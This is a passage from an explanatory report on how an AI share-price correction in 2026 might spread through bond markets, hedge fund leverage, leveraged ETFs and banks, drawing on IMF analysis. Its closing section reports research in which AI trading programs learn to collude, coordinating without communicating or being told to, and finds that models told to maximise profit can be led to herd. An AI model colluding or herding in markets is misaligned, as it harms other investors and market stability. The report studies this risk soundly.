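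But if the same growth raises the interest rate on all of the debt by half a point, interest payments rise by 0.5 percent of GDP, which cancels the gain. The gain would come first, because governments pay the higher rate only as they replace old bonds. Even so, Georgieva warned that growth alone could not reduce US debt fast enough, according to International Business Times' *IMF Urges U.S. to Cut Deficits as Bond Yields Surge* (2026).

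### How higher yields hurt AI companies

Higher yields raise the return that investors require from shares. In the earlier valuation example, a permanent rise of one percentage point in the required return cut the share price by 25 percent. If expected growth also rises by one percentage point, the price does not change.

The effect of rising yields on AI shareholders depends on the cause. Shareholders may lose little if yields rise because AI is making the economy grow faster. But an oil shock or a loss of confidence in public finances raises the return investors require without improving AI companies' prospects. Most of the 2026 rise came from oil and debt, yet share prices in many countries reached records, probably because investors also expected higher profits. Those prices now depend even more on companies earning the expected profits.

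Higher yields also make borrowing more expensive for AI companies. An extra 1.1 percentage points on $200 billion of new bonds costs $2.2 billion a year. That is only about 0.3 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 operating cash flow implied by the forecasts. A neocloud or data centre developer with little spare cash could have much more trouble, particularly if it has to refinance a construction loan.

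Rising yields also reduce the value of government bonds that lenders hold as security for loans. Borrowers may then have to provide more bonds or repay part of what they owe, which can force them to sell other assets, including AI shares.

### Would investors buy government bonds in an AI correction?

In many past crises, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, which pushed yields down. After the dotcom boom, the US ten-year yield fell from more than 6 percent in early 2000 to below 4 percent in late 2002. The fall made borrowing cheaper and gave bondholders gains to set against their losses on shares.

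An investor with $60 in shares and $40 in ten-year Treasuries yielding 5.36 percent would lose $12 if shares fell by 20 percent.

| Change in the ten-year yield | Gain or loss on bonds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | $3.20 gain | $8.80 |
| No change | None | $12.00 |
| Rises by 1 point | $2.90 loss | $14.90 |

Falling yields would therefore offset only about a quarter of the loss on shares, and rising yields would make the total loss about a quarter larger.

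How yields move in a correction will depend largely on its cause. If AI earns less than investors hoped, AI companies will probably build and borrow less, and inflation should ease. Central banks could then cut rates, and yields would probably fall. Yields above 5 percent have much more room to fall than yields near 1 percent did at the start of the pandemic.

If inflation or public debt starts the correction, bonds could fall along with shares. A.Moneim (2026) reported in *Global financial stability risks rise as Middle East war fuels market volatility* that shares dropped around the world from late February 2026 as the war raised energy prices and inflation expectations. Government bonds gave investors little protection because rising yields pushed their prices down as well.

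French shares, French government bonds and the euro also fell together in October, according to Yicai. The gap between French and German ten-year yields widened to 1.78 percentage points, the most since the euro crisis in late 2011. Investors may therefore still want safe bonds in a crisis but avoid the bonds of governments whose finances worry them.

In their April scenario for an AI correction, IMF staff assumed that the term premium would rise, not that investors would rush into Treasuries. That assumption is cautious and is not the most likely outcome. If AI disappointed, lower inflation and weaker investment would push yields down, and the term premium would have to rise a lot for yields to increase overall.

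### What a disorderly rise would look like

Wu uses "disorderly" to describe a market in which sellers cannot find buyers at reasonable prices, and at times there may be no obvious buyers. When Yicai asked for precedents, Wu named 1993–94 and 2003–05, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates. Both periods hurt emerging markets and riskier assets, but neither caused much trouble for the financial system, because central banks had good reason to tighten policy. He worries that this time could be different because global debt is higher than ever.

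Britain had a disorderly rise in government bond yields in the autumn of 2022, after the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Pension funds that had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds suddenly needed cash and had to sell bonds, which pushed yields higher still. The Bank of England bought bonds to stop the spiral.

In October 2026, Wu did not think the main markets had reached that point, but he considered a disorderly rise more likely than a year earlier. IMF staff judge how well a bond market works partly by the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which widens when trading becomes difficult. They also check whether similar bonds have similar yields. Traders normally buy an unusually cheap bond until the difference disappears, so large differences suggest that traders are short of money or unwilling to take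 risks.

| Market | Trading conditions in the October GFSR, according to 后 |
|---|---|
| United States | Good in recent months, with modest gaps between buying and selling prices |
| Euro area and Britain | Improved, with similar bonds closer in yield |
| Japan | Still getting worse, with volatile yields and wider price gaps, especially for long bonds |

Japan's central bank used to hold down long-term yields by buying bonds whenever yields rose too far. Since it ended that policy, investors have had to work out bond prices themselves, and yields have swung more. This volatility could spread to other countries' bond markets, because Japanese institutions own many foreign bonds and may sell some if yields at home become more attractive.

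Good trading conditions can worsen quickly when governments have a lot of debt to sell. AsiaOne reports that nearly 30 percent of the debt of the G7 countries and Spain now matures within a year. If a government's debt equals 100 percent of GDP and yields rise by one percentage point, refinancing 30 percent of it adds about 0.3 percent of GDP to yearly interest payments. The government may have to borrow that money too, which would leave investors with more bonds to buy.

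Central banks have also been reducing their holdings of government bonds. They bought the bonds to support the economy and cared little about the price, whereas a hedge fund will sell when it can earn more elsewhere or its lenders want their money back. In April, IMF staff found that yields had begun to react more to government bond auctions, which suggests that new debt was already becoming harder for the market to absorb.

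### How borrowed money amplifies a move

Government bonds are safe for an owner who can wait for repayment, but an investor who buys them with borrowed money may not be able to. Hedge funds usually borrow through a repurchase agreement, or repo, which is in effect a short loan secured by the bond. The fund sells the bond to a lender and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more.

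Suppose a fund buys $100 million of ten-year Treasuries with $5 million of its own money and $95 million borrowed in the repo market. If yields rise by a quarter of a percentage point, the bonds lose about 2 percent of their value, or $1.9 million, which is almost 40 percent of the fund's own money.

The fund now has $3.1 million of its own in bonds worth $98.1 million. If the lender still wants the fund to cover 5 percent of the value, it issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or security. A fund without spare cash has to sell about $36 million of bonds to meet the call. If many funds sell at once, yields rise further and more margin calls follow.

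### The Treasury basis trade

Most of the growth in hedge funds' Treasury holdings comes from a safer strategy called the basis trade. According to Randall, hedge funds owned about 9 percent of all US Treasuries in 2025, up from about 4 percent in 2022. The IMF's April annexes estimate the basis trade at roughly $1 trillion.

In this trade, a fund buys a Treasury with repo money and at the same time sells a Treasury future, a contract to deliver a Treasury on a later date at a price fixed now. Many pension funds and asset managers prefer futures because they need little cash upfront, and their demand can make futures slightly expensive compared with the bonds. The hedge fund tries to earn the difference:

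yearly return = (money received on delivery − bond price) / bond price × 360 / days held − repo rate

This example simplifies the formula that IMF staff use. Suppose the bonds cost $100 million and the fund receives $101.05 million for them 90 days later, including interest. That is a gross return of 4.2 percent a year. If repo costs 4 percent, the fund keeps 0.2 percent, or $200,000 a year. That is tiny on $100 million but adds 4 percent a year to the fund's own $5 million, which is why hedge funds borrow so much for the trade.

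The futures also protect the fund against a rise in yields. If the bonds lose $1.9 million, the futures normally gain about the same amount, so the fund's own money stays close to $5 million. A basis trade is therefore much less risky than an unhedged bond position with the same debt.

But the hedge works only while the prices of bonds and futures move together. In a rush for cash, investors sell the bonds they own, and bond prices can fall further than futures prices. Lenders may also become nervous and ask funds to cover a larger part of each purchase. In the stressed case below, the futures gain only $1.4 million and the lender raises its requirement from 5 to 7 percent. (The table assumes that the fund has no spare cash and leaves out the deposit that it must keep at the futures exchange.)

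| | Bonds without futures | Basis trade in normal conditions | Basis trade under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on bonds | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Gain on futures | None | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Fund's own money left | $3.1 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| Share it must cover | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Bonds it must sell | $36 million | None | $34 million |

The fund under stress has lost only a tenth of its own money but has to sell almost as many bonds as the fund without a hedge. When it closes part of the trade, it sells bonds and buys back futures, which pushes the two prices further apart and causes losses at other funds. If the whole $1 trillion trade shrank by the same proportion, funds would have to sell more than $300 billion of Treasuries, perhaps within days. Many funds keep spare cash, so the real figure would probably be lower.

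A fall in yields can also leave a basis-trading fund short of cash. Its futures position loses money, and it has to pay that loss to the exchange in cash straight away. Its bonds have gained value, but the fund has to sell them or borrow more against them to raise the cash. A rush into Treasuries during an AI correction could therefore also put pressure on basis traders.

Repo borrowing is another weak point because funds often have to renew these loans every day. In the example above, an average repo rate of 4.2 percent would wipe out the profit. IMF staff used past returns to estimate a weekly loss that the trade should exceed only 5 percent of the time. Losses exceeded that estimate 10 percent of the time in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, then did so less often. When the staff assumed that repo rates would jump by a quarter point every week for eight weeks, the estimated loss grew to about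 8 percent. They annualised that figure and scaled it up to reflect the trade's growth since 2019, so it is not the loss on a single fund's position.

In normal times, the trade keeps bond and futures prices in line and gives the US government another large group of buyers, without whom yields might be higher. By October, hedge funds had reportedly repaid part of their repo borrowing against US and euro area bonds without obvious strain in the repo market. But IMF staff thought the remaining debt was large enough to make a disorderly sell-off possible.

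In March 2020, when the pandemic set off a worldwide rush for cash, hedge funds abandoned many of these trades and added to the selling of Treasuries. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of the bonds within weeks to restore order. Inflation was low then. The Federal Reserve could step in again, but large bond purchases would be harder to reconcile with the higher interest rates it is now using to fight inflation.

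## Could an AI correction turn into a financial crisis?

An AI correction could turn into a financial crisis if it forced indebted investors to sell, left lenders short of cash and made banks cut back. A fall in share prices alone would probably not cause a crisis. Wu told Yicai that a correction might be only a market event, but could threaten financial stability if heavily indebted investors amplified it.

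Whether an AI correction becomes a financial crisis depends less on the size of the losses than on who bears them. US shares lost several trillion dollars of value after the dotcom boom, but the recession that followed was mild and there was no banking crisis. Losses on risky US mortgages in 2007 and 2008 were smaller, but banks and funds had used borrowed money to invest in those mortgages. Lenders could not tell which of them would fail, so they stopped lending to one another.

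AI shares have already fallen sharply once without a crisis. On 22 October 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers' shares, dropped 6.7 percent, leaving it more than 26 percent below its late June high, according to Yicai.

### Hedge funds and margin loans

Stan reports that hedge funds' gross equity positions plus margin loans have grown since 2024 to about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP. That is roughly $10 trillion. A margin loan is money a broker lends a customer to buy shares, with the shares as security.

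The 15 percent adds the value of investments to the value of loans, so it doesn't measure debt. It also covers much more than AI shares, and "gross" positions normally include bets that a share will fall, which make money in a correction. It is more useful as a rough guide to how much of the stock market depends on investors who might have to trade in a hurry.

Peck calculates from IMF data that hedge funds alone financed $7.7 trillion of their nearly $13 trillion in assets by borrowing. The other $5 trillion or so is investors' money, so the average fund holds around $2.60 of assets for each dollar of investors' money. If those assets fell by 10 percent and the funds had no hedges, investors would lose about 26 percent.

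Derivatives add to this exposure. The value of these contracts depends on another asset, so a fund can use them to bet on a share without buying it. Hedge funds' exposure, counting the full amounts these contracts refer to, rose from $13 trillion in 2013 to more than $40 trillion in early 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*. Many of the contracts offset one another, so the funds could not lose anything close to that sum.

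For the hedge fund chapter of the October GFSR, IMF staff gathered data on more than 25,000 funds in 78 countries, going back to 1990. They found that the funds usually help in calm markets. If an insurer needs to sell a large block of shares, for example, a hedge fund may buy them slightly below the usual price and wait for the price to recover. The insurer gets its cash, and the price falls less than it otherwise would.

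In a crisis, the same funds may be selling too. Hedge funds increasingly own the same shares, and the overlap among the largest has grown since 2022. IMF staff found that during past periods of stress, the shares most exposed to these crowded positions had volatility about 10 percentage points higher than the least exposed, and fell 4 points further from peak to trough. Shares also fell further if the funds that owned them had more debt, or if those funds' investors tended to withdraw money at the same time. Crowding and debt together had a stronger effect than either alone.

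Four percentage points is a modest difference. If the least crowded shares fell by 20 percent, the most crowded would fall by about 24. Part of the gap may exist because hedge funds choose shares that are already volatile. But these results come from past episodes, and the funds are now larger and hold more similar positions.

Hedging gives a fund less protection when many others hold the same positions. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money owns $150 of AI shares and has bet $100 against other companies' shares. Its net exposure is only $50, so a 10 percent fall in the whole market would cost it $5. If AI shares fall by 10 percent and the others by 2 percent, it loses $15 on its AI shares and gains $2 on its bets against the others, a net loss of $13. To reduce its risk, it then has to sell AI shares and buy back the others. If many funds do this, AI shares fall further behind the rest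 of the market. Automated trading could make this happen faster.

The near-failure of the hedge fund Situational Awareness in the summer of 2026 showed how a crisis can start and be contained. The fund had borrowed heavily to invest in AI shares. When the shares fell in July, it made large losses, received margin calls and had to sell. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought much of its portfolio at a discount, and there was no wider crisis. Peck reports that the finance professor Christian Lundblad regards such losses as a normal part of investing.

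The rescue depended on a buyer that had cash and no urgent need to sell. Such buyers are harder to find when many funds are in trouble at once. A fund may also raise cash by selling whatever is easiest to sell, including the Treasuries in its basis trades, so losses on AI shares can affect the bond market.

Hedge funds' losses can reach banks through prime brokerage, the loans, derivatives and other services that large banks sell them. In March 2021, the investment firm Archegos used derivatives with several banks to hold enormous positions in a few companies. When it failed, those banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. Each bank knew what Archegos owed it but not how much the others had lent. Regulators still have this problem. Hedgeweek's *IMF calls for closer monitoring as hedge funds expand market footprint* notes that hedge funds disclose little about their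 positions.

Ordinary investors with margin loans can usually withstand a larger fall before they have to sell. Suppose an investor buys $200 of shares, half with a loan, and the broker requires the investor's own money to make up at least 30 percent of their value. The margin call comes when the shares are worth less than $143:

value at margin call = loan / (1 − required share) = $100 / 0.7 = $143

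That is a fall of 29 percent. An investor who bought chipmakers' shares on these terms at the June high would have been close to a margin call by 22 October. Margin loans therefore cause little selling in a small correction but can cause a lot in a large one, because many investors get margin calls at similar prices.

### Funds that sell after every fall

Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) have to sell after even a small fall in the price of the asset they track. An ETF is an investment fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A leveraged ETF promises a multiple of an asset's daily return, and a single-stock version does this for one company's shares. If the share price rises by 3 percent in a day, a fund with twice the exposure should gain 6 percent.

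Take a fund with $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to an AI company. The share falls by 10 percent, so the fund loses $20. It now has $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. To get back to twice its money, it needs $160 of exposure and has to sell $20. In general:

amount to sell = fund's money × fall × multiple × (multiple − 1)

| Fund with $100 | Result of a 10% fall | Exposure it must sell |
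|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | Loses $10 | None |
| Twice the daily return | Loses $20 | $20 |
| Three times the daily return | Loses $30 | $60 |
| Opposite of the daily return | Gains $10 | $20 |

Even the fund that bets against the share has to sell after the price falls. Its bet has shrunk to $90 while its money has grown to $110, so it must sell more to increase the bet. After a price rise, all three kinds of leveraged or inverse fund have to buy. Their trades therefore push prices further in the direction they are already moving, usually near the end of the trading day.

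The effect on a share's price depends on how large the funds are relative to normal trading in the share. If funds with twice the exposure hold $10 billion and the share falls by 10 percent, they have to sell $2 billion. That hardly matters if daily trading is $40 billion, but it could move the price a lot if it is $4 billion.

Investors in these funds can cancel out the selling or make it worse. In the example, if they put in $10 after the fall because they expect a recovery, the fund has $90 and its $180 of exposure is already twice that, so it doesn't need to sell. If they withdraw $10 instead, it has $70 and must sell $40. Many buyers of leveraged funds have tended to buy after a fall, which reduces the selling until they lose confidence or run out of money.

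Wu told Yicai that single-stock leveraged ETFs are very popular in parts of Asia but are still a fairly small share of the global market. An IMF background paper found that they were growing very fast, and Wu thinks they could eventually become a systemic risk if that continues. In August, Yicai reported that South Korean retail investors were moving into highly leveraged American funds despite rules at home. Their money can therefore add to swings in US shares as well as Korean ones.

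Option sellers can have a similar effect. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. As the share price falls, the option seller faces a larger loss and may sell shares to protect itself. In April, IMF staff said both option sellers and leveraged ETFs could amplify a fall in share prices.

### Pension funds, insurers and private lenders

Pension funds and insurers should be able to soften a correction. Most of what they owe is not due for years, and most do not buy shares with borrowed money, so they can wait for a recovery or buy while others are selling.

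Vamvakidis and Wu give several reasons why this may work less well than it used to. Pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell, including private credit. They also use more derivatives, which can require them to provide cash at short notice, as happened to British pension funds in 2022. A fund with $100 of assets that needs $10 in cash has to sell an eighth of its easily sold assets if they total $80, but a quarter if they total only $40. The fund then sells mainly listed shares and government bonds, even if its managers would rather keep them.

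These institutions also increasingly rely on the same asset managers. A manager that decides to reduce its AI holdings may sell for dozens of clients at once, so pension funds that appear independent can end up selling together.

Some private lenders have a different weakness: they have promised companies credit on demand. Suppose a private credit fund has promised ten companies up to $10 million each. It expects no more than two to ask at a time, so it keeps $20 million available. In a downturn, six ask for the full amount. The fund now needs $60 million, so it has to raise another $40 million by borrowing from a bank, calling on its investors or selling loans.

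Companies may ask for the money before they need it because they fear it won't be available later, as many did with their bank credit lines in March 2020. Vamvakidis and Wu worry that these requests would arrive just as the lenders were short of cash themselves, leaving less credit for the companies that need it most. A software company with no connection to the AI boom could lose its funding this way.

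A run on private credit seems fairly unlikely because most of these funds lock up investors' money for years. In April, IMF staff found that liquidity mismatches were limited to "semiliquid" funds, which allow some withdrawals at set times, and expected the wider effects to be contained. But private lenders have been trying to attract more individual investors, who often want the option to withdraw. Hedgeweek reported in October 2025 that this could add to withdrawals in a downturn.

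Slow losses are therefore more likely than a sudden collapse. A lender whose investors can't withdraw their money early can survive a bad year, but it may make few new loans while it deals with the old ones.

### What the bank stress test found

Banks own few shares directly, so a fall in AI shares would hurt them mainly through their loans. The IMF uses its Global Stress Test to estimate how much they could withstand. Its staff choose a severe economic scenario, estimate what each bank would earn and lose in it, and compare the remaining capital with regulatory limits. The IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) sets out the previous year's scenario for growth, unemployment, short- and long-term interest rates, and the extra yield on company bonds.

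The main result for each bank is its capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its risk-weighted assets are its loans and investments, with risky ones counting for more than safe ones.

In the 2026 scenario, energy prices jump, inflation and bond yields rise, and AI shares fall in a correction. Banks as a group still have enough capital at the end, but banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fall below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent in the 2025 test.

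Both results can be true because individual banks differ widely from the average. Suppose two banks each have $100 of risk-weighted assets and must keep a capital ratio of 8 percent. One has $15 of capital, the other has $9, and each loses $3.

| | Strong bank | Weak bank | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio before | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| Capital ratio after | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Above the 8% limit? | Yes | No | Yes |

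The weak bank has not failed. It still has $6 to absorb further losses, and it could return to the limit by raising $2 from shareholders, but investors are often unwilling to provide money in a crisis. Without that money, the bank would have to reduce its risk-weighted assets from $100 to $75, for example by refusing to renew loans. If banks with a fifth of the world's assets tried to do the same, many healthy companies would struggle to borrow.

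The rise from 18 to 22 percent does not prove that banks have become weaker, because the two tests used different scenarios. The 2025 test combined a recession with higher inflation, according to the IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025), and the 2026 test added an AI correction. The weak group had also shrunk in the two years before the 2025 test, so it has not grown steadily over the whole period.

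Other tests support the view that large banks are strong. In the US Federal Reserve's 2026 test, all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in a hypothetical recession with 10 percent unemployment, a 30 percent fall in house prices and a 39 percent fall in commercial property prices, according to Markets Media. The Bank of Canada found that Canada's large banks would also withstand a severe scenario, though with higher loan losses. In the spring, the IMF's financial counsellor, Tobias Adrian, said the banking system was "not a worry at this particular juncture", as quoted in The Asian Banker's *Global banking confronts a 1970s scale oil shock with depleted policy space*.

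The main uncertainty is banks' links to hedge funds, private lenders and other nonbanks. US banks' loans to nonbanks grew by 18 percent in 2026, and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30 percent, according to the World Socialist Web Site. IMF staff thought these exposures were probably not a systemic risk on their own but could become "a meaningful source of losses under severe stress".

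A few banks are much more exposed to nonbanks than the rest. In October 2025, Hedgeweek reported that a small number of American and euro area banks had exposures of more than five times their capital. If such a bank lost 2 percent of that money, it would lose more than a tenth of its capital, and a 10 percent loss would take more than half. Collateral should keep losses well below that, unless it consists of assets that everyone is trying to sell.

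Hedge funds object that they use less leverage than banks and have no taxpayer guarantee. They are right about leverage on average, since a typical bank's assets are more than ten times its capital, compared with about 2.6 times for hedge funds. But hedge funds normally lack the deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans that make banks less likely to have to sell everything within days. The most indebted funds, which are likely to fail first, also have more leverage than the average.

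A stress test can miss losses caused by banks and funds reacting to one another. To protect its capital, a bank may demand more collateral from a hedge fund. The fund sells shares, their price falls, and the collateral for other banks' loans loses value. Each bank is acting sensibly, but their combined actions make the losses larger than any of them expected. An AI correction would be most dangerous if it started this process at the weak banks while private lenders were also turning borrowers away.

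### Why households are unlikely to cause a crisis

Households would lose a lot of money in an AI correction, but few would have to sell or default. A household with $1 million in assets, about 30 percent of it in shares (the US average), would lose $60,000 if shares fell by 20 percent.

Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a household that lost $60,000 would spend $1,800 less a year.

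If US households' shares are worth about one and a half times GDP, the same fall would reduce their spending by roughly 0.9 percent of GDP, enough to turn a year of good growth into a weak one. Households abroad that own US shares would also spend less.

The loss of wealth would fall mostly on richer households, because they own most of the shares. But when they spend less, restaurants, shops and builders need fewer workers. IMF staff expect a fall in share or house prices to hurt low-income households disproportionately.

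Even so, lower spending is different from a wave of unpaid debts. In 2008, many Americans owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth, and their defaults caused losses for banks and investors around the world. Households generally have less debt today. Someone who loses $60,000 in a retirement account still has the same mortgage payment and, if they keep their job, the same salary to pay it.

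Unemployment is therefore a bigger threat to banks than the fall in share prices. A household can put off buying a car when its savings shrink, but it cannot pay a mortgage for long without an income. People who bought shares with borrowed money are also at greater risk, because a broker can sell their shares after a margin call and still demand any remaining debt.

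## Could AI trading systems cause a crash by reacting alike?

AI trading systems could cause a sudden crash by reacting alike, but there is little evidence so far that they are more likely than people to do so. In experiments, language models copied other traders less than humans did. The greater danger is that many systems separately reach the same conclusion because they share models, data and goals.

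The risk that AI trading programs react alike is separate from the risk that AI shares are overpriced, because either could happen without the other. For example, the programs could all sell government bonds at once even if every AI company were fairly valued. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at a central banking forum in Sintra, Portugal, Adrian (2026) separately considered whether the value of AI companies is a systemic risk and how AI is changing the work of banks, funds and markets. Vamvakidis and Wu did not include AI traders reacting alike among their three main risks in October.

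### Adrian's warning

Tobias Adrian described the danger in *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?*, an article for International Banker dated 26 August 2026, about seven weeks before the Bangkok meetings. He wrote that the key question had shifted from whether individual firms could use AI safely to whether the whole system would hold up when many firms use similar models, buy from the same few suppliers and "react to the same signals at increasing speed".

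Adrian was then the IMF's financial counsellor and director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, which produces the GFSR. He had held the post since 2017 and left it on 31 August, according to Central Banking's *People moves*. In September, the IMF (2026) announced that Georgieva intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel to the post from January 2027.

Adrian's main point was that supervisors could check every firm, find each one well managed, and still miss a weakness in the whole system. He saw this danger in lending as well as trading. If many banks judge borrowers with similar models and data, they may all become cautious at once, and a company that one bank turns down will struggle to borrow from another.

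A panel at the Bangkok meetings discussed a version of the same danger, in which AI agents at many institutions detect one warning sign and all hoard cash. Markets could then run short of money before people could respond, according to bangkokbiznews' *จะเกิดอะไรขึ้น หากให้ AI คุมการเงินแทนคน* (2026). Vamvakidis chaired the panel, whose four speakers came from Standard Chartered, Singapore's central bank, and the market infrastructure companies Euroclear and SWIFT. Their main subject was tokenization, which could let money and securities move around the clock. A market that never closes would remove the time to think that nights and weekends now give people during a crisis.

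Adrian returned to the subject in an interview published on 26 November. *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026) described him as an IMF adviser and listed AI among several threats he saw, along with strained public finances, leverage, geopolitics and tokenization.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also warned at the Sintra forum in June that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to one signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

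### How one signal could become a crash

The process would start with firms that use similar trading systems. They may buy models from the same few developers, feed them the same news and prices, and give them similar goals. In normal times the goal is profit, but in a crisis firms put survival first, so they sell risky assets and hold on to cash.

A signal then arrives, such as a bad inflation figure or a rumour about a bank. If the systems interpret it the same way, they sell at the same time. Prices fall, which is itself a new signal. Systems that did not react to the original news may now sell because prices are dropping, and lenders may issue margin calls.

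Whether the selling fades depends on how much further selling each fall causes:

total fall = first fall / (1 − f)

Here f is the further fall that each 1 percent drop sets off. If the first fall is 2 percent and f is 0.5, the next falls are 1 percent, 0.5 percent and so on, and the total is 4 percent. If f is 0.8, the total is 10 percent. If f reaches 1, the selling does not fade by itself and stops only when new buyers appear or the sellers have nothing left to sell. (The formula adds the falls together and ignores compounding.)

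In ordinary markets, a large number of traders protects against this because their decisions partly cancel out. Suppose each firm has a 10 percent chance of selling on a given day. On average, 10 percent of firms sell, but the actual share varies from day to day:

variance of the share selling = p × (1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

Here p is the chance that a firm sells, n is the number of firms, and r is the correlation between any two firms' decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the share of firms selling typically is from 10 percent.

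| Correlation between firms | Standard deviation with 100 firms | Standard deviation with 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.2 | 14 points | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 21 points | 21 points |
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |

Adding firms makes a market much steadier if their decisions are unrelated, but with a correlation of only 0.2 between those decisions, even a hundred times as many firms would make it almost no steadier. A market with thousands of participants can therefore still depend on a few ways of making decisions.

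But similar systems could also stop a fall in prices. If they all calculate that a share is worth $100 and its price falls to $80, they should all buy. Reacting alike causes a crash only if they all sell, for example because they make the same mistake or because their owners need cash.

### Three reasons why AI traders might act together

Economists call it herding when many traders take the same side at once because they copy one another or reason alike. AI programs can also learn to coordinate without anyone telling them to. Copying, similar reasoning and learned coordination need different tests and different remedies.

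| Cause | How it works | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A trader ignores its own information and follows the others | Better information, and prices that adjust quickly |
| Common reasoning | Traders reach the same conclusion separately from the same data | Different models, data and goals |
| Learned coordination | Programs find by trial and error that acting together pays | Testing programs together, and rules against collusion |

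### Do language models copy other traders?

The best-known test of whether AI systems copy other traders is in a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. They had language models play a trading game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with financial professionals.

In the basic game, a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100. Traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time.

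Suppose the first two traders receive good hints and buy. The third receives a bad hint but can work out that the first two had good ones. One good hint cancels the bad one, which leaves a 70 percent chance that the share is worth $100, so on average it is worth $70. If the price were still $50, the third trader should buy despite the bad hint. Every later trader would face the same choice and copy the first two.

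But in the game, the price rises after each purchase. After two purchases it should be about $84, so the third trader should follow the bad hint and sell. The price already reflects what the earlier traders knew, so a trader who copies them counts that information twice.

The language models made the theoretically correct choice in roughly 60 percent to nearly all of their decisions, depending on the model and the version of the game. The professionals did so about half the time. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by investors following the crowd.

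In another version of the game, traders are unsure whether there has been any news at all, so the price adjusts more slowly and copying can be the most profitable choice. When the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to copy in these cases. A trading firm would almost certainly tell its system to make money, so this exception may matter more in practice than the main result. Other variations of the game showed that the models had inherited some human biases.

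### Do they reach the same conclusions?

Hansen and Lee's game is weak evidence about the effects of shared reasoning, because each trader in it receives a separate hint. Copies of the same model that follow their own hints will reach different conclusions whenever those hints differ. If they all receive the same news report, they may all sell, even though none is copying another.

A 2025 experiment by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues tested language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders regularly create bubbles and crashes, even though they know what the asset is really worth. The models kept the price near the true value and produced only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than those of human traders.

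Traders who know an asset's true value and stick to it make a market steadier, even if they are all alike. In a real market, though, nobody knows the true value of an AI company, so traders who share the same estimate raise the risk of a crash if that estimate is wrong.

Trading firms that buy AI models from different developers may still get models that behave similarly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study did not test trading decisions, but the result suggests that better models could make traders act more alike.

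Different instructions can restore some variety. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models followed the strategies they were given. Some bought shares that looked cheap, some bought shares that were rising, and others stood ready to trade with anyone. So a hundred firms using one model could behave quite differently if they gave it different goals. In a crisis, though, many of them might switch to the same goal, raising cash.

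The ECB, the euro area's central bank, has published an experiment that is closer to a run on a fund. AI agents act as investors in a mutual fund and choose whether to withdraw their money. An agent may withdraw because it rates the fund's assets as poor, or only because it predicts that others will withdraw.

Suppose ten investors each have $10 in a fund. Anyone who leaves today receives the full $10, but the fund has to sell assets early and gets only 80 cents for each dollar of value. (These numbers are invented.)

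| Investors who leave | Assets the fund must sell | Left for each remaining investor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $10.00 |
| 1 | $12.50 | $9.72 |
| 5 | $62.50 | $7.50 |
| 8 | $100.00 | Nothing |

No investor loses if they all stay, but an investor who expects half the others to leave should leave too. An investor who thinks the others use the same model has good reason to expect them to make the same choice.

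The researchers compared language models with simpler programs that learn by trial and error. The two differed in how readily they coordinated and how they responded to changes in the economy. To predict whether a fund would face a run, supervisors would therefore need to know which kind of program its investors use.

There is less evidence from real markets. The IMF's October 2024 GFSR included a chapter on AI in capital markets. In a blog post about it, *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), Nassira Abbas and colleagues reported that AI had featured in more than half of patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19 percent in 2017. Exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Several AI funds traded even more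 during the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF staff saw as a possible sign of herding.

That is only a hint, because companies patent many ideas they never use, and human investors also traded heavily in March 2020. To show herding, researchers would need to find that AI funds sold the same assets at the same time, and did so more than comparable funds run by people.

### Can trading programs learn to coordinate?

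Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by simulating a market in which several programs had good information about an asset's value. The programs learned by trial and error, like a trader who tries different order sizes and remembers which earned the most. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

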